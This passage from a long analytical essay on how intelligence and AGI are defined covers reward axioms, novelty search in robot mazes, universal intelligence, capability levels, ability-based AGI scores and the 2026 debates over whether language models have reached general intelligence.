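| Transitivity | No cycles | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options doesn't change which is better | Earning as much as possible while keeping average delay within a limit |
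| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Avoiding any risk of a death, whatever the benefit |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same first step before two histories can weaken the preference between them but not reverse it | Pressing whichever button one didn't press last time |

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth. The fifth matters less for universal intelligence than for ordinary reinforcement learning, because Legg and Hutter allow reward to depend on the whole history. One of their environments rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down", which is the last goal in the table. If a task has a fixed length, the environment can give the reward at the end, based on everything that happened.

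The other axioms do restrict what reward can express. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximize its income while keeping its average delay to 10 minutes or less. Plan A earns 50 dollars an hour with a delay of 10 minutes, plan B earns 80 with a delay of 15, and plan C earns 40 with a delay of 5. The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Now suppose it tosses a coin every morning and follows C on heads. If it follows A on tails, it averages 45 dollars and 7.5 minutes. If it follows B on tails, it averages 60 dollars and 10 minutes, which earns more and is still within the limit. The company now prefers B to A, although C is the same in both cases.

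No fixed fine for each minute of delay can produce both preferences. For A to beat B, the fine must be more than 6 dollars a minute, but for the mixture with B to beat the mixture with A, it must be less than 6. An engineer would probably add a rule to the reward instead, and Bowling and colleagues discuss a long line of research on such constrained problems.

Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives either 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between receiving 0 and receiving 1. If it always chooses 1, it averages a total of 1.5, with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always exactly 1. An agent that dislikes variance enough will choose the second strategy, which requires it to remember the first step. In this case, they propose solving the problem by making the reward depend on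 the earlier result as well.

If "goal" is read more loosely, reward can express almost anything. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is a particular way of behaving that doesn't depend on memory or chance, a designer can give a reward of +1 for each action that matches it and −1 for every other action. But the designer then has to know the right action in every situation, so the agent has little left to work out. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals as behaviour because it reduces the agent's part to carrying out instructions.

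Abel and colleagues accept reward as one language for goals and ask researchers to be open to others. They focus most on the completeness axiom. People may be unable to compare happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with breakfast, except in some particular respect. Completeness is also the axiom that best captures Weinbaum and Veitas's concern. A baby has no preference between becoming a nurse or a geologist, which isn't the same as finding them equally good. Reward can therefore represent the goals of an agent whose preferences are complete and consistent, but not how an agent acquires such preferences.

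### Reaching a goal by ignoring it

An experiment with simulated robots offers practical evidence on whether an agent must pursue a goal to reach it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks that drive a robot through a maze in a limited time. The robot's only inputs come from six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that show the rough direction of the exit. Evolution begins with small networks, copies the ones with the highest scores, and gradually adds connections.

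Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of scoring a network. The usual way is to measure how close the robot is to the exit when its time runs out. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and measures how far the robot stopped from where others stopped:

ρ(x) = the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

Here x is the place where the robot stopped, and the neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared. If the three nearest neighbours are 10, 20 and 30 centimetres away, the robot scores 20. If it stops in a crowded dead end with neighbours at 1, 2 and 3 centimetres, it scores 2. The program still checks whether any robot has reached the exit, but uses the result only to end the search.

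The mazes contain dead ends that are close to the exit but separated from it by a wall. A program that selects the robots closest to the exit keeps those stuck in these dead ends and discards any that start along the correct route, which at first leads away from the exit. Lehman and Stanley call such a measure deceptive and compare it to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart and loosens when they push them together.

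According to Quanta Magazine (2019), they ran the evolution from scratch 40 times. Novelty search reached the exit in significantly fewer attempts than selection for closeness. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison on harder mazes and added a third method, which rewards robots for stopping where the program didn't predict. These are the numbers of successful runs out of 100:

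| Maze | Selection for closeness | Novelty search | Surprise search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0 | 85 | 99 |
| Extremely hard | 0 | 48 | 67 |

A baseline that selected networks at random also failed in every run on the extremely hard maze, so novelty search's advantage doesn't come merely from dropping the goal. Novelty search records where robots have been and pushes later ones to go elsewhere. Once robots have explored the dead ends, the only new places left are along the route through the maze.

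The result weakens goal-achievement definitions less than the title *Abandoning Objectives* suggests. Straight-line distance to the exit, the measure that fails, is only a proxy for the goal of reaching it. If an examiner treats each whole evolutionary process as an agent and rewards it for reaching the exit, a goal-achievement definition ranks novelty search first. An agent that planned far enough ahead would also leave the dead end, just as a far-sighted agent climbs Legg and Hutter's slide.

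It is harder to judge how often goals are deceptive outside such mazes. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* generalises that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a measure of progress towards it will help. This is plausible for inventions, since someone in 1800 who wanted a computer and funded only work that resembled one might have ignored research on electricity. But the mazes can't show that it is true in general, because their designers made them deceptive, as *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) states. In an open field, selecting robots for how close they get to the exit would produce robots that drive straight to it.

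Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search is "not a panacea". It suits problems where measures of progress are misleading, where the experimenter can tell which differences in behaviour matter, and where the situation limits what the system can do. A maze meets all these conditions. Its walls limit where a robot can stop, and the stopping point is a relevant way to describe behaviour when the task is to reach a place. If the program had rewarded unusual patterns of wheel movement instead, robots could have kept finding new ways to spin without leaving the start. Lehman and Stanley found that the result held up with more detailed descriptions of behaviour, and that two-legged robots evolved for novelty walked significantly further than robots evolved to walk far. The method therefore works beyond mazes, but in both cases a person chose what would count as new.

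### Five cases

The table applies one goal-achievement definition and two learning definitions to the same five systems. The verdicts follow from the definitions.

| System | Universal intelligence | Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Open-endedness, as Hughes and colleagues define it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with frozen weights that learns within its context | High, if it adapts well in many environments | Can be high, but its training counts as prior knowledge | No, for an observer who has learnt its training data |
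| Block's giant lookup table | As high as that of the system whose answers it stores, until the table runs out | Zero | No, because it is finite |
| Biological evolution | No score until somebody chooses an agent and a reward | No score until somebody sets tasks, and then very low | Yes, unless the observer subtracts all the chance involved |
| Curious agent that finishes nothing | Low, unless discoveries earn reward | Zero | Yes, if its output stays novel and learnable |
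| Scientific community | High, if it counts as one agent | Above zero, but it needs a great deal of experience | Yes, for an observer who can keep up |

**Frozen weights.** A language model might be told in its instructions that "blick" means red, use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation, and retain nothing of this the next day. Legg and Hutter define an agent only by how it responds to its history, so it makes no difference to them whether knowledge is stored in the weights or in the text so far. Under the 2023 definition by Abel, Precup and colleagues, an agent learns when it switches between members of a chosen set of behaviours, so the answer depends on the set. If each member is a complete setting of the network's weights, the model never switches and has stopped learning. It is learning if the members are fixed habits, such as always calling red things "red", because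 it switches between those. The model combines the first section's expert and novice, since it can learn a new job in an afternoon but has to learn it again the next day.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up, in a table, a stored reply to everything said so far. Such a table is impossible in practice, because 26 letters and a space allow about 10¹⁴³ messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block argued that the machine could pass as a person in conversation and yet seem to have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter concede that his argument applies to any test of external behaviour, including theirs, but reply that they "simply do not care" how an agent works, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems.

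That reply is consistent, but it shows that the argument that successful agents must learn uses "learning" in a very weak sense. The table's answers depend on the conversation so far, so it can start using a new word correctly after somebody explains it, although nothing in the table ever changes. Chollet's formula gives the table zero because it contains the complete solution from the start, but an examiner has to look inside the machine to reach that verdict. Goertzel's efficient measure would also penalize the table heavily for the memory it uses.

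**Evolution.** Universal intelligence applies to evolution only if we treat a population or a species as an agent and specify its reward. Survival is the natural choice, but Legg and Hutter note that if survival or the number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Some biologists also doubt that selection explains why life has become more complex. Lehman and Stanley report that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attributed this to drift. Life began near the lowest complexity a cell can have, so random change could extend the range of complexity only upwards. If Gould was right, evolution produced its most impressive results without pursuing them even in a loose sense. Learning definitions based on novelty would still apply to those results, but goal-achievement definitions would not, because there would be no goal to measure them against.

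Suppose an agent starts a new kind of puzzle every hour, learns something from each, and always gives up just before solving it. What it learns helps it with later puzzles, so it isn't like an agent stuck in front of a noisy television. Chollet's formula still gives it zero, because it never reaches the required level of skill. Although Chollet defines intelligence in terms of learning, his definition, like Legg and Hutter's goal-achievement definition, requires somebody to decide in advance what counts as success. Hughes and colleagues also offer a learning definition, but theirs doesn't have this requirement.

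A scientific community does well under both families of definitions. It achieves goals that others set, such as developing a vaccine, and finds problems that nobody had posed. The main doubt is whether thousands of people with different aims make up one agent. Hughes and colleagues don't need to answer this because they look only at what the community produces. Chollet's measure suits science least, because each discovery may follow years of failed experiments and everything already in the textbooks counts as prior knowledge.

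### Goertzel's change of mind

Ben Goertzel, who popularised "achieving complex goals in complex environments", no longer thinks the phrase covers the whole of intelligence. By 2017, Goertzel and Monroe were arguing that a focus on solving problems and achieving goals captures only part of what is interesting about people, dolphins and crows. They took up Weinbaum and Veitas's idea of open-ended intelligence. On this view, the core of intelligence is changing oneself so as to understand the world in new ways, rather than succeeding at known goals. This change can include acquiring new goals.

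They also criticise Goertzel's own formula because somebody has to choose the measure of complexity. They suggest that much of intelligence may consist in finding the right language for describing the world and the right way to measure complexity. Optimising within a given language would then be "mathematical crunching". In chess, for example, a computer can do the optimising once somebody has described the board, the moves and the aim, but somebody had to invent the game first.

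In 2021 Goertzel went further and described intelligence as open-ended, with no single number or list of numbers that measures it. One can still measure aspects of an intelligent system, and he names three besides skill at achieving goals. "Joy" is the persistence of patterns over time, "growth" is the creation of new ones, and "choice" is, roughly, a pattern that refers to itself and in which a form of disorder decreases. These are odd measures of intelligence on their own, since patterns also persist in a rock and a growing salt crystal creates new ones. Goertzel presents them as values for complex systems of many kinds, so an examiner may be able to use them to judge what is good about a mind, but not to establish that something has a mind.

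He keeps the goal formula, including the versions that account for resources and breadth, as a measure of one aspect. He finds it useful because it leads to simple models of ideal agents, such as AIXI, which engineers can try to approximate by replacing exhaustive search with shortcuts suited to particular goals. But he thinks it is a mistake to understand or build real intelligent systems as maximisers of a single quantity. He would give early AGI systems several objectives, including joy, growth, choice, survival and the safety of humans.

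This view leaves some comparisons unresolved. If one system achieves more goals and another creates more new patterns, Goertzel's account doesn't rank them unless somebody decides how much each aspect matters. He has given up completeness, one of Bowling and colleagues' axioms. He can still say that the first section's expert is better at achieving goals and that the novice has more room to grow, but not which of them is more intelligent.

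## Why formal definitions set no ceiling at human level

Neither Goertzel's formula nor Legg and Hutter's treats people differently from any other agent. An examiner could in principle score a person, a dog and a chess program on the same scale, and nothing on the scale marks the place where the person should come. Legg, now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, has gone further. He said on Google DeepMind's podcast that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit of what is possible. That is a prediction about machines. The claim about definitions is more modest, and one can set out the argument for it in four steps:

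1. The definition's scope is wider than the range of tasks that people do.
2. No term in the definition refers to people.
3. People do not reach the maximum score.
4. The top of the scale therefore lies above people.

Step 4 follows from step 3 alone, and the first two steps only make step 3 likely. A measure of skill at noughts and crosses doesn't refer to people either, but an attentive adult never loses, so no machine can do better against a perfect opponent. The wider a measure's scope, the harder it is to be perfect at everything it covers.

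### A maximum that people miss

Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence "in no way anthropocentric". They also think it could hardly be broader, because any broader well-defined measure would seem to contradict the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted claim that a computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

A person has the maximum universal intelligence only if, after every possible history, she takes an action that no other action beats on average. Suppose an environment shows her a twelve-digit number and asks for it 1,000 rounds later, when she has forgotten it. An agent that behaves exactly as she does, except that it remembers the number in this one situation, gets slightly more reward on average, so its universal intelligence is slightly higher. If a program could imitate her, a slightly longer program could imitate this agent, so an agent can beat her without being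 uncomputable like AIXI.

This shows that there is a gap above people, but not how large it is. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how well a person would do in complex environments. The size of the gap also depends on the reference machine, since Leike and Hutter proved that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the right machine is chosen. If a program could imitate a person, that result would cover her policy too, and on such a machine the ceiling would be almost at her level. But somebody would have to build her habits into the machine, and the measure would then refer to a person.

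Even a huge lead on difficult tasks might barely change the score. An environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so an agent gains almost nothing by mastering it. Legg and Hutter note that short programs contribute by far the most to the sum. However, there are a great many complex environments. Suppose, as an illustration, that all the environments of k bits have a combined weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), which adds up to 1 over all lengths. There are then about 10²⁶ environments of exactly 100 bits, and those longer than 100 bits have a combined weight of 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The real combined weights also decline slowly. A machine that outdid people throughout that last 1 per cent would gain far more than the weight of any single task suggests. But many long programs describe a simple game with random details added, and a person may do as well as any machine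 at those.

### Limits on learning

Some definitions of intelligence based on learning have a maximum, and others don't. Goldfeder and colleagues measure how quickly a system acquires skills. That scale has no natural maximum because a faster computer can always shorten the time, within physical limits. The measure in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) uses information instead of time, and it has a maximum because a learner can't extract more information from its evidence than the evidence contains.

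Suppose somebody hides a prize in one of 1,024 boxes and answers only yes or no. Asking about one box at a time takes about 512 questions on average, while repeatedly asking whether the prize is in the first half of the remaining boxes always takes ten, and no strategy has a lower average. A sensible person would use the second method, so people are already at the maximum for this task, and step 3 of the argument fails.

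Chollet reaches a similar general conclusion in a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement is marginal. He is objecting to talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. That figure makes little sense on any view, because IQ ranks people within a population. With the American standard deviation of 15 points, a score of 200 would correspond to one person in about 76 billion, and only about 8 billion are alive. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, but thinks the post is mostly wrong.

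Chollet is right that there is a bound on how much a learner can get from its evidence, but that doesn't mean people are close to it. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline. Unless Astra had practised on similar games, the typical human player was far from the bound.

As Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness, an open-ended system's output has no last item, because something harder to predict must always follow. A person eventually dies and so can't be infinitely open-ended. This is a weak sense of surpassing people, though, since a running total of coin tosses also meets the definition forever. If the observer is a person, the definition even sets a human ceiling, because output that no person can learn from doesn't count, and step 2 then fails.

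### Room at the top, and the cost of reaching it

A definition that permits superhuman scores doesn't show that anyone can build a system that gets them, just as a speed scale that continues past the fastest cheetah doesn't show that an animal could run at 500 kilometres an hour. The imaginary agent that remembers one more number shows that a slightly higher score is computable, if people are computable, but not that anybody knows how to write the program. Evidence that superhuman systems can be built has to come from real ones, such as the chess programs that beat every human player, and each of these is evidence only about its own task.

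A measure that divides achievement by energy may rank people above machines that outperform them. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so an hour of thought takes about 20 watt-hours. A machine that draws 1,000 watts would have to do the same work in about 72 seconds to use the same energy. A fair comparison would measure the energy a person and a machine each use to do the same task to the same standard. ARC Prize's comparison of brain energy with model prices doesn't do this.

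The examiner must also decide whether to count the energy used in learning. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years. Training a large model takes far more, but its makers can spread that energy over every copy they run. Even if the brain is more efficient by this measure today, it sets no ceiling, because a future machine could be more efficient still. Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition for other reasons, but they call "efficiency of intelligence", meaning intelligence per unit of computation, a key goal of AI research.

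### Definitions that use people as the yardstick

Human-anchored definitions have a different structure. The best known, *Levels of AGI* by Morris and colleagues, rates a system's performance against people and classifies its abilities as narrow or general. The levels below follow *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), and most of the examples come from *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

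| Level | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | – |
| 1: Emerging | An unskilled person | Chatbots of about 2024 (general) |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | – |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 (both narrow) |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo (both narrow) |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | – |

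This scale does have a ceiling, just above the best human. If two chess programs can each beat every living player, and one of them always beats the other, both are at level 5. The scale also has only two categories of generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* adds a category between them for "specialized generalists", and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* grades generality in steps.

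The standard is high because the comparison is with skilled adults, not all adults. Suppose one adult in a thousand can translate Finnish. A system at the 40th percentile of those translators does better than 99.94 per cent of all adults, but it does not reach level 2 for that task. Level 2 for a general system requires median skill at most tasks. No individual is as good as the median practitioner in most occupations, such as translation, surgery and flying, so on a strict reading no person is a "Competent AGI".

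Legg uses human-anchored milestones too, although the measure he devised with Hutter has none. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he calls a system minimal AGI if it can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence comes after that. The two approaches are compatible because each milestone marks a point on the scale, and the formal measure describes the whole scale.

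Forecasts depend heavily on which human standard the question uses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The second standard also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that alone seems a poor explanation for the 69-year gap. Rewording the same standard moved estimates by ten to fifteen years.

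### Ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their method on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed over more than a century by analysing which test results rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and these into many narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues choose ten broad abilities, adapt the tests that psychologists give to people, and award up to 10 per cent for each, so an AI must score 100 per cent to count as AGI.

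| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving novel problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
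| Long-term memory storage | Continually learning new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently, without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The latest model scored is GPT-5, from 2025, so the scores don't describe the systems of late 2026. The paper specifies tasks that anyone can check by hand, rather than an automatic test or a fixed set of questions, and it lets examiners add the best tests available at the time.

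The score for each ability is capped. GPT-5 already has the full 10 per cent for mathematics, and a model that proved important new theorems would get no more. Hendrycks and colleagues cap the scores because they want to measure a well-educated individual and not "a superhuman aggregate" of everything such individuals know. The cap also prevents a system from using brilliance in one field to make up for a gap in another. But because the ten scores are added, a gap lowers the total by at most 10 points, so a system that could never store a new memory could in principle reach 90 per cent. If the scores were multiplied instead, GPT-5's total would be zero, because it scores zero on at least one ability.

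*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the definition's ten abilities with a list of sixteen broad human abilities, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and bodily movement. They did so deliberately, to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. Aguilera Briones credits the definition with fixing its abilities in advance, so that nobody can drop the difficult ones after seeing a system's results. He adds that it tests coverage of many areas without requiring a system to transfer its skills to unfamiliar conditions. It also does not specify whether a system may rely on a person's prompts.

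### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, who argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. (This Chen is a philosopher of science, not the researcher who defines intelligence in terms of prediction.) According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they first argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, because no person has either. They say it also doesn't require a human-like mind or performance beyond human level. Nor does it require a body, they argue, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

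They then assess evidence in three tiers. The first is adequate conversation, as in Alan Turing's test, where judges exchange text messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In a separate San Diego study of March 2025, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. The second tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third, which they call superhuman, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say leading models meet the first two, and that nobody expects an individual person to meet the third. The name "superhuman" is odd, since a few people have made such discoveries.

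Their main argument is that if we judge a person to be generally intelligent from conversation, examinations and work, we should accept the same evidence for a machine. Models invent facts, but people have false memories and biases. This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection, but a weaker one to someone who says that the same evidence means different things for people and machines. An examination result is good evidence that a student can handle unfamiliar problems because the student has seen few past papers, while a model may have trained on nearly all of them.

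Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus develop that objection in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They argue that developers train models on test questions or close imitations of them, and that the models do worse in real settings that differ only slightly from the tests. They cite medical studies in which models stayed accurate even when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after small changes. They also argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learnt to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen, but few would credit them with abstract reasoning. In a recent comparison, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but they were confident where the evidence was thin and people held back. *AGI has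 NOT been achieved*, a blog post of 18 February 2026, relays Capraro's summary of the reply, which also accuses Chen and colleagues of changing the definition.

The accusation rests on an appeal to history that only partly succeeds. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence, but Legg and Hutter reject looking inside the agent, so their definition can't support the argument about processes. It does support the argument about range, because it covers every computable environment rather than a list of tests, but it has no pass mark and so can't establish whether a system has reached AGI. The reply also credits Hendrycks and colleagues with requiring dependable generalisation beyond selected tests. But that paper, which Marcus also co-wrote, bases its score on a fixed list of abilities, and Aguilera Briones finds no requirement in it to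 transfer skills. Some of the evidence is also dated. The reply describes models as weak at reasoning over long tasks and at coping with novelty, but the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 has since risen from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and models as two comparable black boxes. People designed language models and know, in outline, that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without reference to intelligence, whereas we have no such explanation for human behaviour. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. But some mechanism produces everything a machine does, so it is hard to see how any machine could meet this standard, although Vannacci says AGI is possible in principle. If neuroscientists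 explained the brain completely, the same standard would also seem to deprive people of intelligence. Vannacci could answer that people qualify because the concept comes from them, but that would exclude machines from the start.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment's claim to functionalism, the theory that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does, not what it is made from. Functionalism is the main point of disagreement between Chen and colleagues and some of their critics, because someone who rejects it can deny that any test result would be enough. A functionalist can still agree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues that the tests were too easy.

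### Speed, memory and copies

Some philosophers deny that intelligence has a single scale with people at one point on it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI will probably combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, even within one field, and that any method of reducing this mixture to a single quantity is arbitrary. If so, we can't say whether a system that is better than a person at mathematics but worse at remembering conversations is more or less intelligent overall.

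One argument for superhuman machines avoids this difficulty. Computers can run faster than brains, store more, and be copied, so a machine that matched people at every cognitive task would be equal to them in some respects and better in others. It would therefore be ahead overall, however one weights those respects. The uneven scores in the ten-ability table also support this conclusion. By the time GPT-5's successors match people at the abilities where GPT-5 scored lowest, they will probably be much better than people at mathematics.

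*Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a large number of AGIs running at 100 times human speed with enormous memory. But it also assumes that each is much more capable than the best human expert, so the example assumes superiority instead of deriving it from human-level ability.

A machine that only matches people may need all its speed to do so. For example, it might equal a good mathematician only by trying a thousand approaches to each problem. GPT-5 scored only 3 out of a possible 10 per cent for speed on simple tasks. Extra speed also shortens only the thinking. If a research project takes 30 days of thought and 70 days of waiting for cells to grow, a mind that thinks 100 times faster finishes in 70.3 days instead of 100.

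Copying an AI system increases the amount of work done more reliably than its quality. A hospital with a thousand copies of a good AI diagnostician can see a thousand patients at once, without the decades it takes to raise and train each human doctor. But copies share their blind spots. If one misses a certain kind of tumour, the others will probably miss it too, and a vote among them won't correct the error.

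Whether any of this counts as more intelligence depends on the definition. Under universal intelligence, a better memory counts but speed does not, and a thousand copies count only if the examiner treats them as one agent. Chen and colleagues regard speed and efficiency as possible products of general intelligence, not part of it.

Breadth gives the argument a firmer basis. Nobody is the best in every field, so a machine that matched the best person in each field would exceed every individual. It might not exceed people working together. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is mainly social, embodied and collective, which makes an individual the wrong standard. If humanity is the standard, the ability to copy the machine matters a great deal, because the fair comparison is then between a society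 of machines and a human one.

### General relative to which tasks

The claim that people fall short of the maximum always assumes some mixture of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the same is true of generality itself. He measures it as

G = the average performance of an agent, within a resource budget, over tasks drawn from a distribution

The budget covers computation, memory, examples, time and tool use. The distribution gives the probability of each task. On this view, calling a system general without naming the distribution is an undefined claim rather than a false one. Majumdar also considers "human-level" undefined. He calls it a "sociological comparison" because people differ enormously and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to combine the results.

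Universal intelligence also depends on a distribution over tasks, given by the weights 2^(−K(μ)) on a chosen reference machine. Legg and Hutter state their distribution explicitly. The no-ceiling argument needs a stated distribution too, because the room above human level depends on which tasks are counted. A pocket calculator scores far above people if most of the tasks are long multiplications, but people can already get the top score if every task is a game of noughts and crosses.

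Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. Suppose an AGI must succeed on at least 95 per cent of tasks, and a system succeeds on exactly 95 per cent. If 1 per cent of the probability moves from tasks it can do to tasks it can't, it drops to 94 per cent and fails. Its performance has hardly changed, so the pass mark causes the fragility. If performance on each task is scored from 0 to 1, moving 1 per cent of the probability changes the average by at most 0.01.

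A more serious kind of fragility appears under another measure of change that Majumdar considers, which is based on how far each task moves. Slightly rewording every question counts as a small change to the distribution by this measure. But if a model can do sums written in figures and not in words, rewriting all of them in words takes it from passing everything to failing everything. No theorem can establish how often this happens, because it depends on the particular system.

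His final result is that no computable procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary system is an AGI, even when the distribution is fixed, and that a system can't always determine this about itself either. This rules out a perfect general method, but an examiner can still test a system usefully by drawing 1,000 tasks at random from the stated distribution and estimating how many of the rest it would fail.

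## Whether human thought is general or narrowly limited

People generally feel that they can think about anything, but they would probably feel this way even if they couldn't, because they wouldn't notice the subjects they can't conceive of. Yann LeCun calls the feeling an illusion, while Demis Hassabis and the physicist David Deutsch think it is broadly right. The no-ceiling argument doesn't show who is right, since a person could score below the maximum on every formal measure and still be able to understand everything.

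Somebody who calls human thought limited may mean any of three things.

| Claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | No human could ever understand it | Noam Chomsky's analogy: a rat can't learn a maze that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction |
| Slowness | Humans could get there, but not in a useful time | In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent years working out 707 decimals of π by hand, and everything after the 527th was wrong |
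| Inferiority | Humans can do it, but machines do it better | Chess |

Being outperformed by a machine at a task is weak evidence that humans are cognitively closed to it, meaning unable to understand it. Chess programs beat every grandmaster, but the grandmasters know the rules and the aim and, after some study, can often explain why they lost.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck (15 December 2025), LeCun said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes his explanation that we don't notice this because we are general "in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many that we can't imagine.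 Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes an earlier talk in Paris where he called AGI a misnomer and preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI.

His main example was chess. People are bad at it, he said, because choosing a good move means exploring a huge tree of possible continuations, and we lack the speed and memory to do that. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can.

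Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but argued that generality depends on what a system could learn in theory. He called brains and AI foundation models "approximate Turing Machines", after the idealised computer with unlimited memory, and said they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Magnus Carlsen may not play perfect chess, but Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

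LeCun answered, also on X, that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper can compute anything a Turing machine can. But he objected that the person would be extremely inefficient at almost every such computation, and so would do badly whenever time or memory was limited.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, gave a fuller reply in their February 2026 paper. They deny that they confused two kinds of intelligence, because they think people have neither. In their view, people can't act well in every computable environment or adapt to every computable task. They doubt that the brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine, but argue that it wouldn't matter if it were, because with finite memory, time and attention "we handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

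Goldfeder and colleagues also accuse their opponents of circular reasoning. One common argument that human thought is general is based on the wide range of things an educated person can do, such as planning and moving around. Another is based on people's ability to specialise in medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that in both arguments, humans count as general because they can do tasks chosen from human life. The charge is fair against anyone who defines "general" as "what people do", but it doesn't apply to Hassabis, whose standard, everything computable, doesn't refer to people.

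Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen, probably the best human player ever, isn't objectively good at chess, because writing a program that plays far better is no longer particularly difficult. They think we call him good only because we compare him with ourselves. This is good evidence that people are worse than programs at chess, but it isn't evidence about whether human thought is general. Fast Company reports the objection that people can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with "machine savants like calculators".

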